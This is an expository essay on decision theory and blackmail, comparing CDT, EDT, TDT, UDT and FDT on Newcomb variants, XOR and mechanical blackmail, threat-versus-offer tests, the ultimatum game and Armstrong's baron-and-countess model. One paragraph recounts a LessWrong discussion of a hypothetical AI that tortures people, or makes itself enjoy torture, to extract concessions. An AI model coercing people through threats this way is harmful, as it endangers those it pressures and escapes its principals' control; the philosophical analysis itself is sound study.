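The predictor doesn't have to be perfect either. Soares says that the problem works just as well with 99% accuracy, and probably with 51% if termites cost enough compared with the payment. The 51% case holds when the prior chance of termites is 10%. Eve's probability of termites after reading the letter is then 9.6% if she pays and 10.4% if she refuses. The difference is worth about $7,200 to her, so she pays the $1,000. If the prior chance of termites were only 1%, the difference would be worth about $800 and she would refuse.

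An evidential theorist can point out that CDT also gives bad advice in some cases. Soares and Levinstein discuss one from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Death has predicted which of two cities a man will be in tomorrow and will wait for him there. For $1 the man can buy a truly random coin and let it decide where he goes, which would give him an even chance of escaping. EDT recommends buying the coin. CDT does not, because Death's location is already fixed and the coin can't change it. Soares and Levinstein think EDT is right about this case, though for the wrong reason. But the case only shows that CDT has problems too, and Eve still loses $1,000.

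A more promising reply is that XOR Blackmail is a problem only for evidential agents who update on the letter. Before any letter came, a binding promise to refuse would have been no evidence of termites. Eve would have preferred that promise to a promise to pay, and with a 10% chance of termites she would have paid up to $900 for it, since a payer loses $900 more on average than a refuser. An evidential agent who chose a whole policy using her prior beliefs would therefore refuse even without the promise. But this reply gives up ordinary EDT. If Eve wants to bind herself before the letter comes and pays once it has come, her theory is unstable in much the same way as Carl's is in mechanical blackmail.

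Arguably, ordinary EDT might refuse after all if the predictor works by simulating Eve as she reads the letter. The simulation has the same experience as the real Eve, so Eve can't tell which of them she is. The simulation reads a letter whether or not there are termites, so reading one is no longer conclusive evidence of anything.

Whether this is enough depends on how she forms her beliefs when she may be one of several identical readers. If she reasons that someone reads the letter in either case, the chance of termites stays at 10% whatever she does, so she refuses. But suppose she gives more weight to a world with more readers. If she would pay, there are two readers when the house is sound and one when it has termites, which puts the chance of termites at about 5%. If she would refuse, there is one reader when the house is sound and two when it has termites, and the chance is about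 18%. A difference of 13 percentage points is worth far more than $1,000 to her, so she pays. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* calls the probabilities in such problems controversial. The standard example is Sleeping Beauty, in which a woman wakes without knowing whether an experimenter has already woken her once before.

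## Is refusing blackmail the same choice as taking one box?

An evidential theorist takes only box B in Newcomb's problem but pays in mechanical blackmail, so the two choices cannot be quite the same. In Newcomb's problem the agent chooses without knowing what the predictor did, whereas the blackmail victim knows because she has received the letter.

### When both boxes are transparent

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a version of Newcomb's problem, adapted from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006), in which the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor put $1,000,000 into box B if she predicted that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, would leave behind the $1,000 in the other box. The agent sees that both are full and must decide whether to leave the $1,000.

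Carl, who follows CDT, takes both boxes because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. Eve, who follows EDT, does the same. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) explains Eve's choice by representing an agent's policy and act as separate nodes. In the ordinary problem, Eve's act is evidence about her policy, which is evidence about the prediction and so about what is in the box. Once she can see what is in the box, her act gives her no further evidence about it.

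Fiona, who follows FDT, leaves the $1,000. She sets her output for the observation "box B is full" and works out what would follow. If the predictor misjudges her, or correctly foresees that she would take both, she will see an empty box instead. Let *q* be the probability that she takes both boxes in that case. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, her two options are worth

Leave the $1,000: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

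Take both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

(Yudkowsky and Soares print the $10,010 as "$110,00".) In this version, nobody has a reason to leave $1,000 beside an empty box, so *q* is 1, and the totals are $990,010 and $11,000.

Eve can do this arithmetic too, before she looks. If she could wear a blindfold, and the predictor would foresee it, she would face the ordinary problem again. She would take only box B and expect $990,000 instead of $11,000, so she should pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. Yudkowsky and Soares count this against EDT, since a rational agent should not expect to lose by learning something.

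Some versions of the predictor's rule have her fill box B if she predicts that the agent will take only that box, without specifying what the agent will have seen. MacDermott and colleagues point out that an agent could then decide to take only box B if it is empty and both boxes if it is full, which would make every prediction wrong. They avoid this by having the prediction depend on the agent's policy, for example on what the agent would do on seeing a full box. In mechanical blackmail, the blackmailer likewise predicts what the victim would do on receiving the letter.

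### The hitchhiker and the letter

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver rescues a man from the desert only if she expects him to pay her once they reach the city. Yudkowsky and Soares set the payment at $1,000, the value of rescue at $1,000,000 and the driver's accuracy at 99%. A man who would pay loses $10,990 on average, and a man who wouldn't loses $990,000. Adding $1,001,000 to each result gives the totals for transparent Newcomb, so the two are the same problem with a different starting point.

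Even so, many people would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker but take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is because the money in the box is vivid in one problem and death in the desert is vivid in the other, or because keeping the $1,000 feels like betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that such intuitions are poor evidence. If so, the feeling that one should stand up to a blackmailer is also poor evidence, since it may come from anger at her rather than from a view about rational choice.

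Mechanical blackmail has much the same structure:

| | Transparent Newcomb | Parfit's hitchhiker | Mechanical blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent observes | Box B is full | He is in the city | The letter has come |
| The prediction that leads to this | She would leave the $1,000 | He would pay the driver | She would pay the blackmailer |
| Best act if the observation is settled | Take both boxes | Keep the money | Pay |
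| FDT's recommendation | Leave the $1,000 | Pay | Refuse |

In each case, the agent makes the observation only because someone predicted how she would respond to it. In the first two problems, FDT recommends the response that leads to the observation, so Fiona actually sees a full box and leaves $1,000 behind. In mechanical blackmail, however, FDT recommends the response that prevents the observation, so if the predictor is perfect, Fiona never has to refuse.

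The difference matters more when the predictor makes mistakes. If the predictor misjudges Fiona in transparent Newcomb, she finds an empty box and takes the $1,000. A misjudged hitchhiker stays in the desert. Neither could do better by abandoning FDT at that point. But if a blackmailer misjudges a victim, she could still save herself by paying $1,000, and under FDT she refuses.

The version in Drescher's book, as Yudkowsky described it in a 2009 post, is a closer match. There the predictor fills box B only if she predicts that the agent would take it alone whether it looked full or empty, and she is wrong 1% of the time. Someone who would always take only box B gets $990,000 on average, while someone who would do so only if it looked full gets $10,990. An agent therefore does better on average if she is willing to leave the $1,000 behind even when box B is empty, though one time in a hundred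 she has to do it. A misjudged victim who refuses to pay makes the same kind of sacrifice, but she gives up $999,000 instead of $1,000.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a twin

In another problem from Yudkowsky and Soares, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin who reasons exactly as she does, in a separate room. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other player gets nothing. The four payoffs are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the twin's cooperation corresponding to a full box and the agent's defection to taking the extra $1,000. The philosopher David Lewis pointed out the equivalence in 1979.

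Carl defects because his choice cannot affect his twin's. Eve cooperates because learning that she had cooperated would be good news about her twin. Fiona cooperates because the same reasoning produces both her choice and her twin's, and Soares and Levinstein describe her as controlling that reasoning in both places.

Nobody observes anything before choosing here, so updating cannot make a difference. MacDermott and colleagues use this to separate two changes that turn CDT into FDT: choosing a policy without conditioning on observations, and counting logical dependence as well as physical causation. They then consider theories that make only one of these changes.

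Updateless CDT chooses a policy without updating on what the agent observes, but it still counts only the policy's causal effects. It recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, whether or not the agent can see inside box B, on the assumption that the agent's policy physically causes the prediction. It recommends defecting against a twin in the prisoner's dilemma, because the agent's policy does not cause the twin's. Updateful FDT does update on observations, but it treats the choices of anyone using the same decision procedure as depending on the procedure's output. It recommends cooperating with the twin and taking one box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, but taking both boxes when the agent can see that box B is full.

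The paper doesn't apply these theories to mechanical blackmail, but the structure of the problem implies that a follower of updateless CDT refuses to pay and a follower of updateful FDT pays. So ordinary one-boxing can come from either adopting updatelessness or replacing CDT with FDT, whereas refusing to pay after reading the letter requires updatelessness.

Yudkowsky noticed that the prisoner's dilemma can also lead to an infinite regress. An agent should cooperate only if the other player will cooperate if and only if she does, but the other player faces the same question about her, so each has to predict the other's predictions without end. Yudkowsky avoids the regress by arguing from symmetry that two players in the same position who reason in the same way will reach the same answer. A blackmailer and her victim are in different positions, so this argument could not end such a regress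 between them, though mechanical blackmail doesn't create one.

### The verdicts compared

The table assumes perfect or very accurate predictors, and an asterisk marks a disputed entry.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | TDT | UDT and FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes* | One box* | One box | One box |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a twin | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
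| Retro Blackmail (a patch that makes the agent refuse) | Decline it | Adopt it | Adopt it | Adopt it |
| Transparent Newcomb, box B full | Both boxes | Both boxes | One box* | One box |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in the city | Keep the money | Keep the money | Pay | Pay |
| Mechanical and Counterfactual Blackmail | Pay | Pay | Refuse* | Refuse |
| Blackmailer who threatens everyone, demand below damage | Pay | Pay | Pay | Pay |
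| XOR Blackmail | Refuse | Pay* | Refuse | Refuse |

The entries with asterisks in TDT's column assume that the agent recalculates what she has observed. If she holds her observations fixed instead, TDT is roughly what MacDermott and colleagues call updateful FDT. Its verdict then changes on every problem with a visible prediction, including the hitchhiker problem, which Yudkowsky says TDT solves.

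EDT's entry for Newcomb's problem is disputed because Eells's evidential agent takes both boxes. Its entry for XOR Blackmail is disputed because an agent who might be the predictor's simulation could have reason to refuse to pay. CDT has an asterisk because Spohn, a causal theorist, takes one box.

EDT's verdict on Retro Blackmail is inferred from Soares and Fallenstein's description of the case. The agent must decide whether to adopt the patch before it knows whether there will be a virus, so adopting it is favorable evidence about what the stolen copy would do. Of the blackmail cases, this one is most like Newcomb's problem, and any agent that takes one box there also avoids the loss here. When the threat has already arrived, as in mechanical blackmail, EDT recommends paying, as CDT does. Every theory in the table that recommends refusing in that case also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's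 problem, but EDT recommends taking one box without recommending refusal.

### Does the predictor reward irrationality?

Two-boxers have long had to explain why, if they are so rational, they leave with $1,000 while one-boxers leave with $1,000,000. Lewis made this challenge the title of a 1981 paper, *Why Ain'cha Rich?* He, Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and later James Joyce answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. Carl takes all the money in front of him, but the opaque box is almost always empty. A one-boxer almost always has $1,001,000 in front of her and leaves $1,000 behind. They argue that she ends up richer only because the predictor offered her more.

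As Yudkowsky and Soares reconstruct it, this defense of taking both boxes relies on an analogy with the smoking lesion. Giving up smoking to avoid the lesion is clearly irrational, because one already has it or doesn't, and leaving the $1,000 looks like the same mistake. The analogy works against EDT, whose followers seem to give up smoking and leave the $1,000. It is less effective against FDT, whose followers leave the $1,000 but still smoke.

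Yudkowsky and Soares think that, without the analogy, the charge of irrationality assumes what it has to prove. They compare FDT with the rule of choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet. A predictor could reward people for following this rule, but nobody would conclude that the rule was good, because it does badly almost everywhere else. A causal theorist can't dismiss FDT's success in Newcomb's problem in the same way without showing that FDT also does badly elsewhere.

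Mechanical blackmail is a promising case for the causal theorist, who can say that the blackmailer picks out people who would respond sensibly to a letter and leaves alone those who would lose $1,000,000 to save $1,000. He needs no analogy with lesions here, because the victim knows that the program is running, and EDT agrees with CDT that she should pay.

The question about riches also has a less clear answer in blackmail. In Newcomb's problem everyone faces the same closed box, so it is natural to compare all the one-boxers with all the two-boxers, and the one-boxers get $979,000 more on average. In blackmail, one might compare those who refuse with those who pay in either of two groups. The first is everyone a perfect blackmailer examines, among whom those who would refuse lose nothing and those who would pay lose $1,000. The second is everyone who gets a letter, which includes some people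 who would refuse if the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes. In that group, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000.

A defender of FDT compares everyone examined, because a policy affects who gets a letter, while a causal theorist compares only people with letters, because the victim already knows she has one. The same disagreement arises in transparent Newcomb, where, among people who see a full box, those who take both leave $1,000 richer than those who take only box B. So the argument that one-boxers end up richer supports refusing blackmail only for someone who already thinks the victim should judge her policy as if the letter had not come. The gain from refusing is also much smaller than the gain from one-boxing, averaging only $100 at the 0.09% error rate in Yudkowsky and Soares's example.

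Yudkowsky and Soares also ask us to imagine a beloved daughter. They argue that everyone should be glad to hear that she follows FDT, because she will probably do well, and that it would be strange to hide the correct theory of rationality from her for her own good. This argument also carries over to blackmail, but only in part. A parent would want blackmailers to know that his daughter never pays, but if he then heard that she had received a letter and the program was running, he would want her to pay.

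The LessWrong essay *coherent care* argues that an agent is a collection of related decisions with a continuous purpose, so it is a mistake to treat even a problem with a single decision as only that one moment. The essay therefore rejects the compromise of saying that the two sides answer different questions, one about the best act now and the other about the best policy.

### What dominance assumes

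The causal theorist also argues that taking both boxes dominates taking one, because it gets the agent $1,000 more whatever is in box B. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this comparison changes the agent's act while holding fixed an accurate prediction of it. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336.

If we hold fixed how the prediction depends on the agent's decision function, switching from one box to two makes her worse off. In that sense, FDT agents never choose a dominated act. Evidential theorists could also define dominance in their own way, and then not smoking would "dominate" smoking in the lesion problem. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that dominance only restates each theory's way of evaluating options. They prefer to ask how much utility each theory's followers tend to get, but the blackmail case shows that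 the answer depends on which followers one counts.

This reply works better in Newcomb's problem than in blackmail. When Fiona considers taking both closed boxes, she imagines that box B is empty, which is consistent with everything she has seen, but when she considers refusing the blackmailer, she imagines that no letter came, although she is holding one. Carl also doesn't need a dominance argument to decide to pay, as he does in Newcomb's problem, because he knows that the program is running but doesn't know whether box B is full.

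Yudkowsky and Soares accept that Fiona's hypotheticals can contradict what she sees, but deny that this makes her deluded, or at least any more deluded than Carl. In a deterministic world, Carl can perform only one act, but to choose it he has to imagine performing others. Likewise, Fiona's function can have only one output for a given input, but she has to imagine it having others. This is a fair answer to the complaint that she considers impossible things, but it doesn't settle whether she should imagine the letter changing.

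### Fair problems

Any theory will do badly if someone punishes its followers. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 only to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and another who gives it only to followers of EDT. They therefore claim only that FDT appears to do better than CDT and EDT in fair problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair by this standard because the predictor doesn't care how or why the agent takes one box.

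Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't define fairness precisely. Suppose someone has a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while Carl and Eve may win. The game meets their informal definition of fairness because the punishment depends only on what the player does, but it hardly seems fair to Fiona. It would be better to compare her result with Carl's in a game that punishes him for acting like a copy of Carl. However, they know of no general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another. Without a formal definition, they can't prove that FDT does best in all fair problems, and say only that they haven't found a fair one where it loses. Critics have since offered candidates, including Bomb, where FDT tells an agent to take a box she can see contains a bomb.

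Whether mechanical blackmail is a fair problem depends on whether an agent's behaviour includes what she would do if blackmailed, since that is what protects a refuser. Yudkowsky's class of decision-determined problems excluded such cases, but the 2017 paper has to count them as fair because it presents mechanical blackmail as a success for FDT.

This definition also requires accurate beliefs. If Fiona is about to refuse a supposedly perfect predictor, at least one of her beliefs is false, so the situation is not a fair test of FDT, however badly it turns out for her. If she knows how often the blackmailer errs, her beliefs can be accurate and her loss counts, but only as part of an average.

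Some real blackmailers would not be fair in this sense. A blackmailer who chooses victims because they look frightened is responding to their temperament, which may have little to do with whether they would pay. People who follow a particular theory could lose money to him without having made a bad decision.

### How philosophers divide

The causal theorist Wolfgang Spohn argues in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* (2012) that CDT supports taking one box. In his model, the agent represents both her act and the beliefs, desires and intentions that will cause it. These mental states also cause the prediction, so if she settles them in favour of one box, she can count the full box as an effect of doing so.

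MacDermott and colleagues see some similarity between Spohn's theory and updateful FDT, under which a blackmail victim would pay. But Spohn also uses his model to defend drinking the toxin in Gregory Kavka's puzzle. In the puzzle, a billionaire pays someone a fortune for intending, at midnight, to drink an unpleasant toxin the next day, and the money arrives before it is time to drink. Drinking it anyway is much like the hitchhiker paying the driver. It is therefore unclear whether a causal theorist who followed Spohn would pay the blackmailer or refuse.

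In the 2009 PhilPapers Survey, 31% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes, and 21% taking one. The other 47% gave a different answer, which could include not knowing the problem well enough. In the 2020 survey, the latest, 39% favoured both boxes and 31% favoured one. The later survey covered a broader group of philosophers, so the change doesn't show how many people changed their minds. Neither survey included a question about blackmail. The share of one-boxers doesn't show how many philosophers would refuse to pay, because those who take one box on evidential grounds should pay once the letter has arrived.

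## What makes a demand a threat and not an offer?

An updateless agent refuses a blackmailer who can foresee her answer. If she refused every conditional demand for money, though, she could never buy anything, since even a baker hands over bread only if the customer pays. Accepting every such demand would make her easy to exploit, so the advice to refuse blackmail is useful only if she can tell blackmail from trade.

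### One table, two stories

Suppose Alice wants money from Bob, and these are the possible results.

| | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Bob agrees | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses | $9,500 | $0 |

In one story, Bob owns nothing except $11,000 worth of fish, which will spoil tonight because his freezer has broken. Alice has $9,000 and a truckload of ice that a restaurant would buy for $500. She asks Bob for $2,000 for the ice, to be paid after he sells the fish.

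The other story comes from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how to prevent threats. Alice and Bob each have $10,000. If Alice presses a button, she loses $500 and Bob loses everything. She says she will press it unless he pays her $1,000.

Both stories fit the table. Bob can have $9,000 or nothing, so under CDT he agrees in both if he believes Alice will press the button. According to the essay, extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over the gains from trade, because both sides do better with a deal than without one.

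The table omits the case where Alice never approaches Bob. In the ice story, she then ends with $9,500 and he ends with nothing, just as if he had refused. In the button story, they each keep $10,000. If Alice can foresee his answer, a policy of refusing therefore costs Bob $9,000 in the ice story and saves him $1,000 in the button story. An updateless Bob buys the ice and refuses to pay for the button. To decide this, he needs to know how Alice would have treated someone who refuses, but he doesn't need a definition of blackmail.

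### Three tests

The usual definitions start from a default, which is what would have happened if nobody had made the demand. A demand is a threat if refusing it leaves the recipient worse off than the default, and an offer if it doesn't. This comparison can be called the harm test. Extortion is the use of a threat to get something from the recipient.

A second test is what the other party would do if they knew you would never respond. A reader proposed it in a comment on Nesov's *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* (2010), a LessWrong post that questions whether decision theory needs the concept. Yudkowsky later made a similar comparison, quoted in *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025). He thinks a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, unless someone is willing to take a loss to punish particular ways of deciding. Nobody would sell ice to a rock, so the agent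 gains from being able to respond to offers of trade. But it doesn't gain from being able to respond to threats, because nobody would bother to threaten a rock.

The third test is based on costs. Alice would lose $500 by pressing the button, and she would accept that loss only to get money out of Bob. Another of Nesov's readers used this idea to write a definition that relies only on the two sides' preferences, without a default. Under this definition, someone making an offer promises to do something she would rather not do, while a blackmailer promises not to do something she would rather not do anyway.

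The tests often disagree. In this table, the default for the harm test is that the other party does nothing.

| Case | Harm test | Rock test | Cost test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's button | Threat | Threat | Threat |
| Alice's ice, which a restaurant would buy | Offer | Offer | Offer |
| The same ice, if Alice would otherwise pay $500 to get rid of it | Offer | Threat | Threat |
| A passer-by wants $1,000 to save a drowning child he would have saved for nothing | Offer | Threat | Threat |
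| A man who enjoys blowing up cars wants $10,000 to spare yours | Threat | Offer | Offer |
| A man could publish your secret at no cost, but wouldn't bother if you would never pay | Threat | Threat | Offer |

Mechanical blackmail is a threat by all three definitions. The blackmailer would not start the program against someone who never pays, and publication would cost her $1,000,000.

The case of the unwanted ice is less clear. Most people would probably say Alice is driving a hard bargain, but if she knew Bob would never pay, she would give him the ice to save herself $500. One of Nesov's readers linked blackmail to the way nineteenth-century railways fitted third-class carriages with uncomfortable benches so that passengers would pay for second class. People resent this kind of pricing, perhaps because the seller takes extra trouble to make the alternative worse.

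The rock test best matches what an updateless agent does when the other party can foresee her answer. She refuses to pay for the unwanted ice because Alice will then give it away. She pays the man who enjoys blowing up cars, if her car is worth more than $10,000 and she trusts him to keep his word, because refusing would not save the car. The cost test is often easier to apply, since one can see what an act would cost without knowing what the other party would otherwise have done, but it misses threats that cost nothing to carry out.

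### Choosing the default

The harm test counts the passer-by's demand as an offer only because it treats doing nothing as the default. Several of Nesov's readers thought that the default should be what a person ought to do. The passer-by ought to save the child, so on this view he is threatening to do worse than the default. By the same reasoning, selling food to a family so poor that one ought to give it away is extortion, but selling it to anyone else is not. A reader also mentioned firefighters' strikes, in which the city and the union each accuse the other of endangering the public. If the city takes normal service as the default and the union takes fair pay, each side can apply the harm test correctly and conclude that the other is making a threat.

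A blackmailer can also lie about the default. One reader imagined a man who says that a third person plans to hurt you, and that he can prevent it but needs money for his expenses. He is offering a service if this is true, but running a protection racket if the third person works for him.

The rock test needs a default for the victim, even though it seems to avoid the problem by relying on what the other party would do and not on what he should do. Nesov asked which of her options counts as not responding. Someone who gave $1,000 to every rescuer, asked or not, would be just as unmoved by the passer-by's demand as someone who never gave anything. We tend to picture a person who keeps her money, probably because that takes the least effort.

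The rock test also gives people a reason to become callous, because a passer-by who really would let the child drown is making an offer, while a kinder man who asks for the same $1,000 is making a threat. To close this loophole, the victim has to ask whether the passer-by would have become callous if nobody ever paid callous people, and she may have to ask the same about whatever made him callous.

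### Ignoring threats and accepting trades

In an early LessWrong discussion about an AI that threatens to torture people unless it gets its way, Yudkowsky thought it was obvious that one should ignore all threats of blackmail but respond to offers of positive-sum trade, which leaves both sides better off. He said he wasn't sure how to derive this answer, and that it relied on parts of TDT and UDT that nobody had worked out yet.

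The discussion also considered an AI that is already torturing people and asks for something in return for stopping. Its proposal is a trade if it tortures them because it enjoys it, and blackmail if it started in order to get something for stopping. But the AI might have made itself enjoy torture a billion years ago so that it could later make such a proposal. Whether the proposal is a threat or a trade may then depend on events that the person facing it cannot learn about.

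The slogan is also too strong as a summary of UDT. An updateless agent pays an indiscriminate blackmailer if the damage would be greater than the demand, and by the harm test this is giving in to a threat.

### Is "blackmail" only a name for the answer?

Nesov himself is more sceptical. He suspects that a demand feels like blackmail when our minds have concluded, by a process we can't observe, that we shouldn't cooperate, and that we mistake this conclusion for a property of the situation. If he is right, the advice not to respond to blackmail doesn't help anyone decide, because it leaves the hard part, sorting demands into blackmail and trade, to intuition.

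He also asks why the default should matter after the demand has arrived, when the default can no longer happen. If Bob may compare his situation with one that is now impossible, he could just as well choose one in which a stranger gives him $1,000 for nothing. But if Bob ignores the default, he can't distinguish refraining from harm from doing good, and not blowing up his car looks like a gift.

One reply is that Alice could have left Bob alone, and would have if she had known he would refuse. No policy of Bob's would have made a stranger give him $1,000. Nesov didn't dispute that people reason this way, but he asked what in the formal problem justifies it. FDT has the same gap, since it has no general method for working out what depends on the agent's decision.

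Another reader thought the difference was what each response encourages other people to do. If Bob pays blackmailers, people will put more effort into finding out his secrets, whereas if he buys from traders, they will put more effort into stocking things he wants. He would like a blackmailer to choose someone else and a trader to choose him. Nesov agreed that this was the distinction.

He later made a guess that links blackmail to counterfactual mugging. The agent who pays Omega accepts a loss to make another possible world better, while a victim who refuses to pay a blackmailer accepts a loss to make the actual world less probable. Stuart Armstrong, another LessWrong contributor, objected that this description also fits some blackmailers. A man who commits himself to launching nuclear weapons if refused accepts disaster in the world where he is refused, to make that world less likely. Nesov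 answered that the blackmailer, unlike his victim, could also have chosen not to make the threat.

Nesov is right that UDT doesn't need the word "blackmail", since its formula compares policies without using the term. But the replies show that the label can reflect how other people's behaviour depends on the victim's policy, not just how she feels. Someone who can't do the full calculation may still find the label a useful rule of thumb.

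The rule of thumb works badly with criminal law. The state harms offenders, and prisons cost money, so punishment counts as blackmail under the definition based on preferences. Nesov's readers proposed excluding threats that social convention or ethics approves of, or requiring that the harm be unprovoked. *Factors of extortion scenarios* classifies punishment as retaliation, which is harm in response to someone else's harmful or uncooperative act. The essay suggests that people accept such practices when they make the average person better off. Its example is a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency. Such a law is technically extortion for an egoist who would not otherwise help, but most people have reason to support it.

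An updateless agent can decide whether to obey the law without settling whether it is legitimate. Courts generally punish convicted offenders even if the threat of prison could not have deterred them. Being impossible to deter would therefore not keep her out of prison, so she has the same reason to obey as an agent who follows CDT.

### Unfair offers

A demand can pass every test for an offer and still be exploitative. The standard example is the ultimatum game, which two people play once to divide $10 provided by an experimenter. The proposer suggests a split, and the responder accepts or rejects it. If she rejects it, neither gets anything.

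Under CDT, the responder accepts $1 because it is better than nothing, and a proposer who knows this offers her $1. *Ultimatum game* explains that EDT gives the same result, because once she has heard the offer, rejecting it would only be bad news. A responder who predictably rejects anything below $5 does much better against such a proposer. But if she refused every offer even slightly below what she considers fair, she and a proposer who thought $4.99 was fair would both get nothing.

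Yudkowsky's suggestion, which the article reports, is to reject unfair offers only some of the time. Suppose $5 is fair and the proposer wants to keep $6. The responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, so the proposer's average gain is just under $5 and she would have done better to offer an even split. More generally, if the proposer would keep *k* dollars, where *k* is more than 5, the responder accepts with a probability *p* such that

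p < 5 / k

If the responder accepts a $4 offer 83% of the time, it brings the proposer $4.98 on average and the responder $3.32. She gets 68 cents less than if she accepted every time, but proposers who foresee her policy have no reason to offer her $4. The table compares this limit with acceptance rates from one experiment that the article cites, and the last column follows from those rates.

| Offer to the responder | Yudkowsky's limit | People who accepted | Proposer's average gain from them |
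|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | Always accept | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 63% | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 56% | 20% | $1.80 |

People rejected offers, especially low ones, more often than they needed to. The article suggests they may have been compensating for more lenient responders. Suppose most responders accept $3 with a probability of 70%, but a few accept it with a probability of 90%. A proposer who can't tell them apart and offers $3 makes $4.90 on average from the first group and $6.30 from the second. If more than one responder in 14 is in the second group, offering $3 pays better than offering $5, so the others have to reject $3 more often to discourage it. However, people who scored high on a test of reflective thinking accepted $4 about 92% of the time. A proposer would have made about $5.52 from them by offering $4 and $4.95 by offering $5,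 so proposers could have exploited that group a little.

Responders also care about what the proposer could have done instead. The economists Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher found that people are far more willing to accept $2 when the experimenter doesn't allow the proposer to offer more. The responder's payoffs are the same, but rejecting the offer can no longer encourage a better one. One would expect an updateless agent to behave this way, though people may have learned to do so from ordinary life without any theory.

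### Why not pay blackmailers some of the time?

The proposal assumes a fair split, much as the harm test assumes a default. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky assumes a "magical" definition of a fair outcome and asks what an agent should do if she has one. He answers that she should accept less than her fair share only if the other side also gets less than its fair share. People who honestly disagree about fairness can then still make a deal, and nobody gains by pretending to disagree. Armstrong suggested that each side should instead get what the other thinks is fair for it. If you think $5 each is fair and the proposer thinks she should have $6 and you $4, she gets $5, you get $4, and $1 goes to waste. A commenter objected that a player could then raise her demands without reducing her own payoff, so nothing would discourage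 her from harming the other player out of spite.

*Cooperative Oracles* later developed Yudkowsky's idea more formally by giving each player a set of outcomes she regards as fair. But *Ultimatum game* says that nobody has derived his solution from a theory of rational choice. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* uses "logical decision theory" as a collective name for theories such as TDT and UDT. It presents refusing blackmail and sometimes rejecting unfair splits as the kind of results one rule of choice could give. So far, the case for refusing a perfect blackmailer is much better worked out than the case for rejecting $4 with 17% probability.

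Under the second part of Yudkowsky's definition, if bargaining fails, an agent should do worse than she would without any agreement only if the other side does too. He notes that this rules out giving in to blackmail. A proposer in the ultimatum game has a fair claim to $5, so the responder can accept lower offers fairly often without rewarding her for asking for more. Since a blackmailer has no fair claim to anything, any chance of payment gives him an expected profit if he loses nothing by carrying out the threat, and the victim can remove that profit only by never paying.

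If carrying out the threat would cost the blackmailer something, though, the same reasoning allows the victim to pay some of the time. In mechanical blackmail, publication costs the blackmailer $1,000,000. If the victim would pay with 99.9% probability, the blackmailer gains an average of $999 from payment and loses an average of $1,000 from refusal. If she cares only about her average result, she leaves this victim alone, as she would someone who never pays. And if she starts the program by mistake, this victim loses $1,999 on average, instead of the $1,000,000 that someone who never pays would lose.

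This policy has a very small margin for error. If publication would cost the blackmailer only $900,000, she would make $99 on average from the same victim and would have a reason to start the program. The victim therefore has to know quite accurately how much the blackmailer would lose, and the blackmailer has to predict the exact odds of payment. Outright refusal works without this information, but the victim loses far more if the threat comes anyway.

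## What happens when the blackmailer can also commit?

The case for refusing has assumed that the blackmailer adapts to his victim, predicting what she would do and leaving her alone if she would refuse. But he could instead commit to a policy of his own, such as threatening people whatever they would do. If the victim then adapts to his policy, she pays.

### The baron and the countess

Stuart Armstrong describes a blackmailer of this kind in *The Blackmail Equation* (2010), his account of a model that Yudkowsky presented at a workshop. A baron who has had an affair with a countess is considering threatening to reveal it unless she pays him. Revealing it would reduce each person's utility by 100 units, and a payment would move 10 units from her to him.

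| | The countess pays | The countess refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The baron reveals | Baron −90, countess −110 | Baron −100, countess −100 |
| The baron keeps silent | Baron 10, countess −10 | Baron 0, countess 0 |

Whatever the countess does, the baron is better off keeping silent. If he waited for her decision and then did what suited him, he would keep silent, and since she can foresee this, she would refuse. If he acted first, his act couldn't depend on hers. Whether or not he had revealed the affair, paying would cost her 10 and gain her nothing, so again she would refuse. In both cases the best he can get is 0.

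The baron can do better only by fixing a rule before the countess decides and acting on it afterwards. Armstrong calls such a rule a tactic, and the baron has four. When he considers one, he assumes that the countess will know he has adopted it and respond in the way that is best for her.

| The baron's tactic | Her best response | Result (baron, countess) |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal only if she pays | Refuse | 0, 0 |
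| Reveal whatever she does | Refuse | −100, −100 |
| Keep silent whatever she does | Refuse | 0, 0 |
| Reveal only if she refuses | Pay | 10, −10 |

So he adopts the last tactic, which is blackmail, and she pays. Armstrong lists four conditions for this to work. The countess must be unable to react to what the baron does, and he must be able to react to what she does, so he has to act after her. He must also be able to bind himself to a tactic in advance, and she must find it plausible that he has. His tactic is then settled before she decides, and he acts afterward, so she can influence only which half of the tactic he carries out.

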